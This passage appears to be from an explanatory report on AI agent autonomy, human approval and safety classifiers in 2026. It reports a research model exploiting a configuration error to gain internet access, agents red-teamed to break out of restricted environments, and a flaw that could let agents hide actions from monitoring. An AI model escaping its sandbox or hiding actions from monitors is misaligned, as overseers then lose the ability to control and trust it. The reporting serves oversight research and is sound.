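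Developers could keep people in charge with fewer requests for approval if agents asked only before taking irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, so a person would see roughly one request for every 125 actions. However, a Claude model made the estimate, and agents would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably before taking them, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. Human involvement also seems to be lower on harder tasks. Some form of it was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

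Nobody appears to have run a controlled experiment to measure how much output is lost when agents wait for approval. Anthropic reports that business customers who use its classifier instead of manual approval complete about 25% more pull requests. If approvals caused the entire difference, the other customers would be losing a fifth of their potential output. But Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison, and keen users may have switched first. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic marketing article, describes approval as a bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, much as Gwern predicted.

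Feng and colleagues have proposed a test that could provide better figures. An evaluator would first run an agent on a set of tasks without help, then add human involvement one level at a time until the agent reached a chosen success rate. The test would show how much human involvement an agent needs to perform well, but the evaluator would also have to time the people giving approvals to measure how much time the unnecessary ones take.

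Anthropic's results count against a design view that treats any loss of human approval as a loss of safety. The classifier gives the agent more autonomy because no person approves each step, but it blocked far more dangerous commands than the testers did. It still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Pauses and expansion in 2026

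Companies have continued to expand their use of agents. The consulting firm McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. In October, Anthropic announced that the classifier would replace step-by-step approval as the default in most Claude apps, extending its use well beyond programming.

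OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless stopped some of their work that year. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic halted external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

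OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and barred internet access during training. It resumed on 1 October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the suspension lasted 11 days.

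The pauses show that a leading company can stop for days or weeks, which refutes the strongest claim about competitive pressure. They are poor evidence that it could hold back for a year while its rivals continued. Both of OpenAI's pauses followed incidents, and after each it went back to training highly capable agents. The ban on internet access limited what the agents could reach but did not require a person to approve more of their steps, so it reduced their power, in Feng and colleagues' terms, and left their autonomy largely unchanged.

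OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that developers have a real choice, because the company acted on test results before the model could harm the public. But the decision followed a summer of incidents with other models, and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, which made it easier to wait. By December, AISI was publishing test results for a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. So far, developers have mostly held back after harm occurred, and for short periods.

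Outside reviewers have also found problems that the companies missed. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

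A rule that applied to every company would make restraint less of a competitive disadvantage, because no firm could get ahead by dropping a safeguard that its rivals had to keep. Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body test agents and issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which each may operate. A regulator could require these certificates for risky uses. But an agent could be certified for the approver level even if its user approved 97% of its requests, so the regulator would also have to test whether people in that role notice dangerous requests.
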